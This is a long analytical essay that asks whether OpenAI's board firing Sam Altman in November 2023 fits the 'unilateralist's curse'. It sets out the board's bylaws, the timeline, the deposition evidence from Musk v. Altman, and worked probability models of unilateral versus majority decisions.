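# The firing of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board in November 2023 as a case of the unilateralist's curse

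## OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2023 investors valued it at about $80 billion, and a charity with a board of six directors controlled it. On Friday 17 November 2023 four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

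Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the tendency of a group of well-meaning people to take an action too often when any one member can take it on his or her own judgement. It is not obvious that the firing fits this description. Four directors, a majority of the board, signed the decision, and judging the chief executive was part of their job. Yet they consulted almost none of the employees and investors whose cooperation they turned out to need. Neither the court that later heard testimony about the firing nor the law firm that reviewed it described it as a case of the curse, so the label is an interpretation to be tested.

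### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Their stated aim was for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Building such systems takes a great deal of computing power. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a profit-making arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in February 2018.

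The profit-making arm followed in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap and anything above it belonged to the charity. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times what they had put in. The charity's board controlled the company, and investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. By 2023 OpenAI had added further layers of companies, but the charity's board still controlled them all.

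The directors therefore had an unusual fiduciary duty. A fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of someone who manages others' affairs to put those people's interests first. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, but OpenAI's founders wrote in the charter that their "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". They also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. OpenAI's lawyers wrote the same priority into the operating agreement of the profit-making company, under which the duty to the mission and the charter takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, has published the clause. Humanity cannot vote directors out, so only the state attorneys general, who supervise charities, had authority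 over the board.

Dismissing a chief executive was well within the job of a nonprofit board like OpenAI's. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that nonprofit directors customarily oversee managers rather than manage the organisation themselves, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among their most important tasks. If they conclude that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, he said, it is appropriate to discharge that person. Musk's lawyers had engaged Schizer at $1,500 an hour (Mendocino Voice, 2026), though little in this part of his evidence is controversial. The board could also halt the company's work on AGI. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts an on-stage interview, less than two months before the firing, in which a director was asked whether she would really do so if circumstances called for it, and demurred.

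Microsoft, the largest outside investor, had put $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and it supplied computing power that OpenAI depended on. In return it held a right to part of the future profits, which The Fletcher School describes as capped at 100 times the initial investment. It had no seat or vote on the nonprofit board. As a result, the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally" (in the everyday sense of the word), without conferring with investors, according to Karen Brenner, a specialist in law and business quoted in Fortune (2023).

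### The directors and Mira Murati

The board had recently shrunk. Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during 2023, and nobody had taken their places by November. Six people remained, three of them OpenAI employees:

- Sam Altman, a co-founder, was the chief executive and had earlier run Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups.
- Greg Brockman, also a co-founder, was the company's president and chaired the board.
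- Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was the chief scientist.
- Adam D'Angelo was the chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in November 2018.
- Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, meaning that they did not work for OpenAI. They also held no equity in it. They and Sutskever were the four directors who voted to remove Altman.

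The four directors chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to replace Altman as interim chief executive. She ran the company's research, product and safety work but was not a director.

### From the vote to the agreement

All times are Californian.

- Thursday 16 November: D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.
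- Friday 17 November: At about noon the directors told Altman on a video call, and OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman lost the chairmanship in the same announcement and resigned from the company that afternoon.
- Saturday 18 November: Talks began about bringing Altman back. On that day or the next, as Sutskever recalled in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the directors also spoke with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger that did not go ahead.
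- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, Sutskever among them, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.
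- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, was to chair a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, while Altman and Brockman stayed off it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few corporate firings have been documented so extensively, but the material is uneven, and most of the people who supplied it had something at stake.

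Much of the press coverage in November 2023 relied on anonymous sources, and outlets repeated one another. For example, many readers learned from Fortune, which was citing Axios, that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard of the firing one minute before the public did. The coverage has mostly held up on times, places and offers, but it was much weaker on motives. On 22 November, reports linked the firing to a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning code-named Q*. Under oath, McCauley instead cited "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders.

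Participants also made statements under their own names, though the four directors explained very little at the time. Toner gave a long public account in May 2024. She had taken part in the board's deliberations, which most of the anonymous sources had not, but she was defending a decision that had led to her losing her seat on the board. The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the affair. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents, as Good Morning America reported. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings that the former directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report from the lawyers, so outsiders cannot check how they reached those conclusions. The summary deserves some weight because the inquiry was broad, but less than a published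 report would.

Books and long investigations followed in 2025 and 2026. Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, reconstructed the firing from insiders' accounts. At Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, a lawyer for OpenAI read him two of her sentences about his thinking. Sutskever, who had never spoken to Hagey, confirmed the first, that he had been waiting for a moment when the make-up of the board would allow Altman to be replaced. He denied the second, that he had expected the employees to cheer, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Hagey was right on the first point and exaggerated the second, which seems a fair guide to how far to trust a careful reporter's account of someone else's thoughts.

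Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had more documents to work with for their New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), which opens with the secret memos Sutskever sent to fellow directors in autumn 2023. They also drew on papers by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the whole as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Such memos are good evidence of what Altman's critics believed and when, but weaker evidence that the critics were right, since Sutskever wrote his to make a case. Farrow and Marantz also reported that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, sent a journalist negative information about the board while helping Altman to return, which is another reason for caution about the anonymous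 stories of that weekend.

### Musk v. Altman

The richest source on the firing is Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, which claimed that they had abandoned the charity's mission and enriched themselves. In 2025, lawyers on both sides took depositions (sworn testimony outside the courtroom) from most of the main figures. They asked at length about November 2023, over the objections of Sutskever's lawyer, who thought much of the questioning irrelevant. The newsletter Sources reported that the court unsealed partial transcripts before the trial. In May 2026, jurors in Oakland watched recorded testimony by Murati, McCauley and Toner.

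This evidence has two advantages over the earlier evidence. The witnesses faced penalties for lying and questions from lawyers looking for lies and mistakes. The lawyers also showed them documents from the time, including 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which neither had written for a jury. At around 2:30 a.m., Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad."

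The testimony also has weaknesses. Sutskever was speaking almost two years after the events, and he often answered that he did not remember. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, whose value his lawyer told him not to disclose, and he thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He also conceded that he knew some of what he told the directors only at second hand. Murati's testimony has a different problem. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her testimony that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But in November 2023 she publicly supported his return, and hers was the first signature on the employees' letter. Where a witness's later account conflicts with the messages of that weekend, the messages are more reliable evidence of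 what the witness was doing at the time.

Lawyers for the two sides also chose the questions. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and OpenAI's wanted to show that the directors had been careless. An answer that helped the side asking, such as Sutskever's remark to OpenAI's lawyer that the process "was rushed", is still evidence, but it deserves less weight. Schizer's criticisms of OpenAI also deserve less weight, because he was answering hypothetical questions on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts in them.

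The trial did not settle whose account was true. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had said that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported. But on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Fortune (2026), the statute of limitations gave him three years, and the jury made no ruling on the merits of his complaint. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of the charity's trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case, and one of Musk's lawyers promised an appeal. Even a verdict on the merits would have concerned what OpenAI's leaders did with a charity, and the jury did not have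 to decide whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they were right to remove him for it.

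## How the unilateralist's curse works

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account of the curse. In one of its examples, a group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help others prepare defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. All the scientists want what is best and assess publication honestly, but the one with the most favourable estimate of it determines the outcome.

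One real case dates from 1859, when a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues are less sure how to judge the case of The Progressive, a magazine whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Probably only four governments knew the secret at the time, and all four had kept it. The staff thought ending nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb.

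### The model

Suppose N agents are each considering the same initiative. Its true value for the common good, V*, may be positive or negative and is the same whoever acts. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus an independent random error, d. An agent acts if their estimate is above zero, and the initiative goes ahead if at least one agent acts.

Now take an initiative that is in fact harmful, so that V* is below zero. An agent wrongly favours it if the error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d must be greater than −V*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the probability that a given agent makes this mistake is

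p = 1 − F(−V*)

The agent holds back with probability 1 − p. Since the errors are independent, the probability that all N agents hold back is (1 − p)^N. In every other case somebody acts, so the probability that the harmful initiative goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, for example, that V* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). An agent then decides wrongly only if it overestimates by more than one standard deviation, so p is about 0.16. P is about 0.50 with four agents and 0.65 with six. The table compares this with the opposite mistake, in which nobody takes an initiative that would have done an equal amount of good.

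| Number of agents | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.002% |
| 20 | 97% | practically never |

A single agent misses good initiatives as often as it undertakes bad ones. As the group grows, it almost stops missing good initiatives, because every agent would have to be too pessimistic at once, but it undertakes more and more bad ones. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that the probability of an initiative being undertaken rises towards 1 as the number of agents increases, unless the initiative is so bad that no possible error could make an agent estimate its value as positive.

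When several agents can each act alone, one of them may cause harm even if they all have good judgement. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten well-meaning organisations that each judge a tricky case correctly 90% of the time. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead with a harmful plan.

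An action taken in these conditions may still be more likely to be good than harmful. In one of their examples, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of initiatives varies around zero, with the same spread as the errors, so half of them are worth taking. One agent deciding alone would take half of all initiatives, and 25% of those taken would be harmful. Four agents who could each act alone would take 80%, and 38% of those taken would be harmful. Most of the actions would still be good, so the dismissal of Altman could have been the right decision even if it was a case of the curse.

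### The winner's curse and Condorcet's jury theorem

The model is adapted from auction theory. When several bidders estimate what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the winner overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, except that the agents want what is best for everyone, while bidders want a bargain for themselves.

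Adding members has the opposite effect when a group combines its judgements. Under the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. The average estimate also gets closer to the truth as people join, while the highest estimate moves further above it. With six agents and standard normal errors, the average is typically off by about 0.4, but the highest estimate is about 1.3 too high. If the six agents in the worked example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would take the harmful initiative less than 1% of the time instead of 65%, without any additional information.

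The curse therefore depends on several conditions, which the firing would have to meet at least roughly to count as an example:

- There are several agents, and any one of them can bring about the outcome alone. If two or more have to agree, one person's overestimate is no longer enough.
- The agents share an aim. They disagree about whether the initiative serves the common good, and would all drop it if they knew it did not. People who act out of self-interest can also do harm, but that needs no special explanation.
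- Their estimates are fallible and independent. The errors need not lean towards optimism, and in the model they are symmetrical. If the agents all make the same mistake together, adding more of them adds less risk.
- They do not pool their judgements. Each acts on his or her own estimate and makes no allowance for what the others think, or for the fact that none of them has acted.

### Spoiling and reversible actions

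When an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, any one person can block it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr has to stay. A more practical example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest belief that the resolution would do harm.

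The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If a good initiative (V* = +1) needs all six agents to take part, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate. A decision can face both problems if a few people can start it and many others can then stop it by refusing to cooperate.

The HIV scientists cannot take back their discovery once it is public. The curse is milder when people can undo an action, but it remains, because undoing a mistake uses resources and the damage may happen before anyone notices the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues add that agents who disagree may waste effort repeatedly reversing each other's actions.

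### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. It applies in what they call a unilateralist situation, where each member of a group can carry out or block an initiative whatever the others think. In that situation, people should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. This includes blocking an initiative, so someone with a veto should become more reluctant to use it. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle.

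The most obvious remedy is deliberation. If the agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, they may agree. But talking takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. In some cases sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, as it is for the HIV scientists. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

Agents who cannot talk can instead discount their own estimates. Experienced auction bidders similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because winning would suggest that they had overestimated it. Someone considering acting alone should likewise ask what the initiative would be worth if their estimate were the highest in the group. Using the same assumptions as before about values and errors, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it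 is above 1. With four agents, the higher threshold cuts the chance of taking the harmful initiative in the worked example from 50% to about 9%. But the group would also miss the equally good initiative about 6% of the time, where before it almost never did. To work out the threshold, each agent has to know or guess how many others could act. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations, partly because the value of a real decision rarely comes as a single number.

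The third way is deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People keep their own opinion about the initiative but let the group, or someone in it, decide. Even an arbitrary rule would work, such as leaving every decision to the tallest person who could act. That person is no more likely to overestimate the initiative's value than to underestimate it, so the group loses its bias towards action. But nobody would accept such a rule, and it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest more realistic norms.

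One way to avoid the curse is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if everyone doing so would remove the curse. Many institutions already assign a decision to a particular body or require a vote. Informal arrangements can also work. In the early 2000s, after two studies were published that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice. Deference fails where no institution covers everyone involved. If each country follows its own law on geoengineering, for example, the most enthusiastic country still decides for the whole planet. An institution may also be biased, and deferring to it passes the bias on.

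Another norm is to seek a majority vote among those who could act alone, and to accept the result. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one person's extreme optimism cannot decide the result. In the paper's calculations for five agents, a vote does almost as well as knowing the true value. When a vote is impossible, people can imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would be in favour. Groups can also create a procedure where none exists. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

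Under these two norms, a board that has the legal authority to make a decision and makes it by majority vote looks more like a remedy for the curse than an instance of it. But much depends on who should have a vote, which Bostrom and colleagues leave open. They imagine three agents who could take an initiative, two of whom favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. A vote among the three would approve it. It might seem morally better to count everyone affected, or, if the aim is accuracy, everyone competent to judge. But outsiders may lack the information needed to decide, and giving it to them may be impossible or dangerous.

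### Would rational people escape the curse?

The agents in the model are naive, in that they never consider what it would mean if they were the only one willing to act. An earlier paper on juries, *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), studied what happens when people do reason this way. If a jury can convict only unanimously, a juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict. A calculating juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may infer that, in that case, the others have seen strong evidence, and so vote to convict as well. Requiring unanimity can therefore make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person, and the risk can rise as the jury gets larger.

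*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on an online forum, applies this reasoning to the HIV scientists. Suppose there are four of them, publication is as likely to be good as bad, each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time, and each plans to publish if their impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression can reason that their choice matters only if the other three stay silent, which will happen only if all three have unfavourable impressions. With three impressions against one, the chance that publication is good is only 10%, so the scientist should stay silent too.

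But if all four reason like this, they all stay silent whatever they think. Their silence is then no evidence of their impressions, so each of them has a reason to publish after all. Scientists with a favourable impression can avoid this problem by publishing only some of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical agents cannot communicate, none of them can improve the result by departing alone from the best strategy they can all share.

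This limits the model, since the probability of a mistake no longer has to approach 1 as the group grows, but the risk can still be high. If fifteen scientists decide without conferring, and their impressions are right 75% of the time, each should publish on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper would then come out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they were naive. Any one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

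Most people do not reason this way either. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, ran a voting experiment to test whether people draw the right conclusion from the possibility that their vote will be decisive. Between 50% and 80% of participants did not, depending on the feedback they received. They mainly struggled to learn from a hypothetical event instead of one that had happened. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reported that the mistake persisted when participants had gained experience and when the experimenters gave them hints.

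Other results are more encouraging. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that many people in groups of three and six voted strategically when the rule was unanimity, although the groups' decisions did not always match the theory. Firms bidding in US federal auctions also seem to allow for the winner's curse, but they can learn from repeated auctions. Directors rarely dismiss a chief executive, so the naive model is probably a better guide to how they would behave.

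### Is acting alone mostly good?

Another objection is that history seems to favour people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise it with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues called such implications embarrassing and also discussed Galileo, who by the same logic should perhaps have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

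They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won the imaginary vote if it had included outsiders, such as the American public. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can choose the voters after forming an opinion can justify almost anything. Their best reply is that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. In that case the curse, though still a bias, would have done some good by pushing behaviour closer to the right level of deference.

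Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, thinks those other reasons still apply. People conform by reflex and out of loyalty to their friends, and institutions punish dissent, sometimes just by withholding money and promotion. A general principle of conformity would add to these pressures. Hornbein would prefer that people who oppose an action argue about the specific harm it might do. His examples of good unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. These are odd counterexamples to the model, because the Nazis and the slaveholders did not share Schindler's and Tubman's aims. A commenter on Hornbein's post made the same point about Ellsberg and Galileo. When the people who object to an action have different aims, their objections are poor evidence about whether it serves the common good.

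Hornbein's point about existing pressures is harder to answer. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people's instinct to conform may already offset the curse, in which case a conscious effort to conform would go too far. Bostrom and colleagues had largely accepted this in 2013, when they compared adopting their principle while leaving other biases in place to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. So the case for holding back depends on the setting and on how much pressure people there already face to conform.

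Stuart Armstrong, who had proved the result about identical agents, later made a similar argument about institutions. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he agrees the theory is correct but thinks society has often dealt with the problem already. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on for further tests, even if most others would not, because many later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He says future artificial intelligence combines all three.

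Armstrong's argument applies ambiguously to a board's decisions. A board is one of the institutions that societies have developed to stop individuals from acting on their own judgement, but it acts at the end of the process. The drug researcher can safely be too optimistic only because other people will check the drug later. When a board dismisses a chief executive with immediate effect, the checking has to happen before the vote.

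## Whether a majority vote of the board was unilateral

No director of OpenAI could dismiss Sam Altman alone. Dismissal required a majority of the board, and a majority voted for it on 16 November 2023. The firing therefore seems not to meet the first condition of the curse, that any one of several people can bring about the outcome. Whether the vote was unilateral also depends on how that majority formed and whether the decision also needed the agreement of people who had no vote.

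### What the bylaws allowed

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws it adopted in January 2016. Under those bylaws, the directors sat as the board, which ran the charity and appointed its officers. They were also the charity's "members", a little like shareholders in an ordinary company, who elected and removed directors. The bylaws set different rules for using each set of powers.

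As members, the directors could remove a fellow director at any time, with or without cause, and they did not have to meet to do it. They could act by written consent, "without prior notice" to the others, if those who signed would have made a majority at a full meeting, which meant four signatures on a board of six.

As the board, they could also remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. The minority had more protection here, though. Any two directors could call a special meeting, but every director had to receive at least 48 hours' notice. The board could act without a meeting only if all the directors consented in writing. To dismiss Altman immediately, four directors would therefore have needed written consent from Greg Brockman and Altman himself.

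The members could use their powers to get round this. Four of them could first remove Altman and Brockman as directors, without notice. Those four would then be the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. The known facts fit this sequence. The four directors signed a document instead of holding a full meeting, Altman lost his seat as well as his job, and employees complained in a letter quoted by Field that the directors had "removed Greg Brockman from the board". According to a post cited by Fortune, Brockman had not known that there would be a meeting to fire Altman.

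OpenAI must have amended its 2016 bylaws before the firing. Those bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but nine were serving at the start of 2023. They also made the president the chief executive, but by 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. A majority of the board evidently kept the power to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which draws on David Schizer's analysis for Musk's lawyers, reports that a simple majority of the nonprofit board was enough until October 2025.

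### From nine directors to six

Three directors left the board in 2023: LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, venture capitalist Shivon Zilis, and former Republican congressman Will Hurd. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reports that senior directors had been leaving for some years, often citing conflicts of interest, and calls six an unusually small board for a company of OpenAI's value.

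The departures raised Altman and Brockman's share of the votes from two out of nine to two out of six, but Ilya Sutskever cared more about who had left. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that this happened through a series of rapid departures. He could not remember exactly who had left or why.

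Nobody filled the empty seats. Electing a director took a majority, so at least four of the six directors had to agree on a candidate. The independent directors had three votes, Altman and Brockman had two, and Sutskever belonged to neither group. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whose comment the programmer Willison (2023) reposted, thought the deadlock was deliberate, because anyone who gained even a temporary majority could appoint one ally after another until the majority was permanent. In Gwern's view, Altman and the other directors all understood this and so could not agree on anyone.

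Gwern's example was Altman's attempt to remove Helen Toner. Without her, three votes out of five would have been a majority. Sutskever might well have given Altman the third vote, since he testified that he had supported her removal "at least at one point".

Gwern was an outsider who inferred people's motives from the voting rules. The explanation is plausible, but the board may also have had trouble finding candidates without conflicts of interest, as it probably would have if such conflicts kept driving directors away.

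The rules favoured whichever side acted first, because a majority of the members could remove directors, elect new ones, change the size of the board and rewrite the bylaws. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience "in board matters", but even experienced directors might have hurried if they thought they could lose their majority within weeks.

### The model with a vote

To apply the model to a vote, we can keep the assumptions of the earlier worked example and suppose that removing Altman was a mistake (V* = −1). Each director wrongly favours removal with a probability p of about 0.16. If any one of the six could act alone, the chance of a mistaken removal would be about 65%.

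If any four of the six have to agree, the chance is the sum of three cases: exactly four are wrong, exactly five are wrong, or all six are. There are 15 ways to choose four directors out of six and six ways to choose five, so

P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. This still assumes that all six directors have open minds. Altman and Brockman would almost certainly have voted against removal, so all four of the others had to be in favour. The chance that all four are wrong is p⁴, or about 0.06%, roughly a thousandth of the chance when one director is enough.

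The table also shows the opposite mistake, in which the vote fails although removal would have been right (V* = +1). It includes OpenAI's nine-member board from the start of 2023, when removal needed five votes.

| Votes needed for removal | Wrong removal goes ahead | Right removal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of six | 65% | 0.002% |
| Any four of six | 0.7% | 5% |
| Five of nine, with two certain to vote no | 0.2% | 8% |
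| Four of six, with two certain to vote no | 0.06% | 50% |

The last row describes a board that leans heavily towards keeping its chief executive. Each of the four directors would recognise a justified removal 84% of the time, but all four would do so only about half the time. Any one of them could block the removal by refusing to sign, which is known as spoiling. A board in OpenAI's position would therefore tend to dismiss its chief executive too rarely.

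By the same arithmetic, filling the empty seats would have improved the board's judgement. Adding three open-minded directors reduces the chance of missing a justified removal from 50% to 8%, and raises the chance of a wrongful one only from 0.06% to 0.2%. The four directors had enough votes to elect new colleagues before deciding about Altman, but recruiting them would have taken time, and Altman might have found out.

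None of these figures estimates the real chance that the directors were wrong, and the last row is implausibly optimistic. If removal was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, four independent votes in favour would make the odds that it was right nearly 800 to 1. No contested decision about a chief executive deserves that much confidence. The figure assumes that the four directors erred independently. If they had all relied on the same evidence and made the same error, four votes would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance of a wrongful removal would go back up to 16%, still far below 65%. Correlated errors can remove the protection a vote provides, but they cannot make a vote as risky as letting any director act alone.

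Since October 2025, removing OpenAI's chief executive has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks. This threshold is higher than a simple majority, but directors who are employees no longer get a vote. With six open-minded non-employee directors, four votes would be enough, as in the table's second row. The choice of directors probably matters more than the fraction. Even before this change, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that firing Altman again was possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice, because the nonprofit board was now "much more tightly under his control".

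### The case for calling it a remedy

By Bostrom and colleagues' definition, the firing was not a unilateralist situation, because no director could remove Altman alone. The curse also does not apply if each group of four directors is treated as an agent able to act without the rest. A board of six has 15 such groups, but only one was left with Altman and Brockman opposed, and a single agent is not subject to the curse.

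The directors also followed two of the paper's norms by using an existing institution and taking a majority vote. The board's authority was already known outside OpenAI. A week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had praised OpenAI at a conference in Paris for being a nonprofit, unlike a company "entirely controlled by one human being". He meant Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*.

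Many people nonetheless saw the firing as a seizure of power. Fortune (2024) called it a "coup" and the four directors "plotters". Those words fit the directors' secrecy, but a coup normally takes power from the people who lawfully hold it, and here those people did the firing.

One objection is that two of the six directors, Altman and Brockman, were shut out. Their votes could not have defeated the four in favour, but a meeting would have given them a chance to answer the charges, which could have changed the other directors' estimates. If either had changed one director's mind, the removal would have failed.

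Bostrom and colleagues give a reason for sometimes leaving people out of a vote. They imagine five countries, each able to carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to accept the result of a vote, but the fifth wants to vote too and intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. Including the fifth country may be unfair, because it would influence the others without being bound itself. Sutskever had a similar concern about Altman, whom he expected to make the directors' discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. If Sutskever was right, there was a case for denying Altman a vote, but not necessarily for refusing to hear his side, since directors can question a chief executive without giving him a say in the decision.

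### Waiting for a majority

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He told jurors much the same in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). This long period weakens the comparison with an ordinary vote, because a person who wants a chief executive gone can wait for a favourable moment and needs to win only once. Over a long enough period, a majority may form by chance, much as somebody in a large group is bound to be too optimistic about acting.

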